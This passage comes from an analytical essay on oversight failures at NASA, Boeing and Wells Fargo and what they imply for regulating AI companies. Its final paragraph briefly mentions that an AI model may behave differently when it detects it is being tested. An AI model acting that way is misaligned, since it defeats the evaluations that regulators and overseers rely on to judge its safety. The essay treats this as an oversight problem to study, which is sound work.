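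Such an authority would have many exceptions to review. The shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, and over 3,000 of them had waivers from NASA's safety requirements. A reviewer who sees thousands of waivers and very few accidents will find it hard to treat the next waiver as urgent.

NASA set up a technical authority under its chief engineer before shuttle flights resumed in July 2005. On the first flight, the shuttle lost another large piece of foam. Before the next one, in 2006, the chief engineer and the head of safety both recommended against launching. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. The flight ended safely. Unlike the requests for pictures in 2003, the warning had reached the person in charge, but Griffin still had to decide whether to launch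 while also being responsible for finishing the station.

The shuttle then flew 22 more times without a loss before it retired in 2011, but that is little evidence of whether the reforms made it safer. NASA had lost two shuttles in the 113 flights before the reforms. If the risk per flight had stayed the same, the chance of completing the last 22 without a loss would still have been about two in three. Between Challenger and Columbia, NASA had also flown 87 times in a row without losing a shuttle, while foam kept falling off.

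A rival explanation favours neither remedy. The shuttle was a fragile, experimental vehicle with no good means of escape, and its budget had lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power in a decade. The Columbia inquiry listed resource constraints and compromises in the original design among the causes, along with schedule pressure and culture, and urged the government to replace the shuttle as soon as possible. On this view, better overseers could have reduced the danger, but only more money or a different spacecraft could have removed most of it.

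### Cases chosen because they failed

This section covers Boeing, Wells Fargo and NASA because each had a serious failure. Other manufacturers have countdown clocks and other banks have sales targets, but most never have a comparable disaster. Studying only failures can't show how much such pressure raises the risk. It also makes safety committees look less effective than they are, because it leaves out the accidents they prevented.

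Investigators also know which failure to look for. The House committee's staff could search an estimated 600,000 pages of records for anything about MCAS. A Boeing engineer in 2015 saw the question about a single sensor among many others, most of which led to nothing. Wells Fargo's directors received lists of 20 to 40 major risks at a time. Some of the warnings that look obvious in an inquiry would have been hard to pick out beforehand, so a reform that only sends more warnings to senior leaders could make the important ones harder to find.

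AI companies differ from all three organisations in ways that make oversight harder. Airlines record every flight, and after a crash independent investigators can examine the wreckage and flight recorders. Wells Fargo could count dismissals and empty accounts, but AI companies have few comparable accidents to count. AI regulators have also had only a few years to learn, and even the FAA, founded in 1958, and the Federal Reserve, founded in 1913, missed serious problems at companies they had supervised for decades.

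AI products also change much faster. The 737 MAX was launched in 2011 and took more than five years to be certified, whereas OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and released a successor about two months later. Wells Fargo's asset cap lasted longer than ChatGPT has existed. A similar limit on an AI company's computing power or releases could give its managers the same reason to repair their controls, but many generations of models could pass while officials decided whether the repairs worked. The officials would also need to decide in advance what evidence justifies lifting the limit, which is easier for a production line than for a model that may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.
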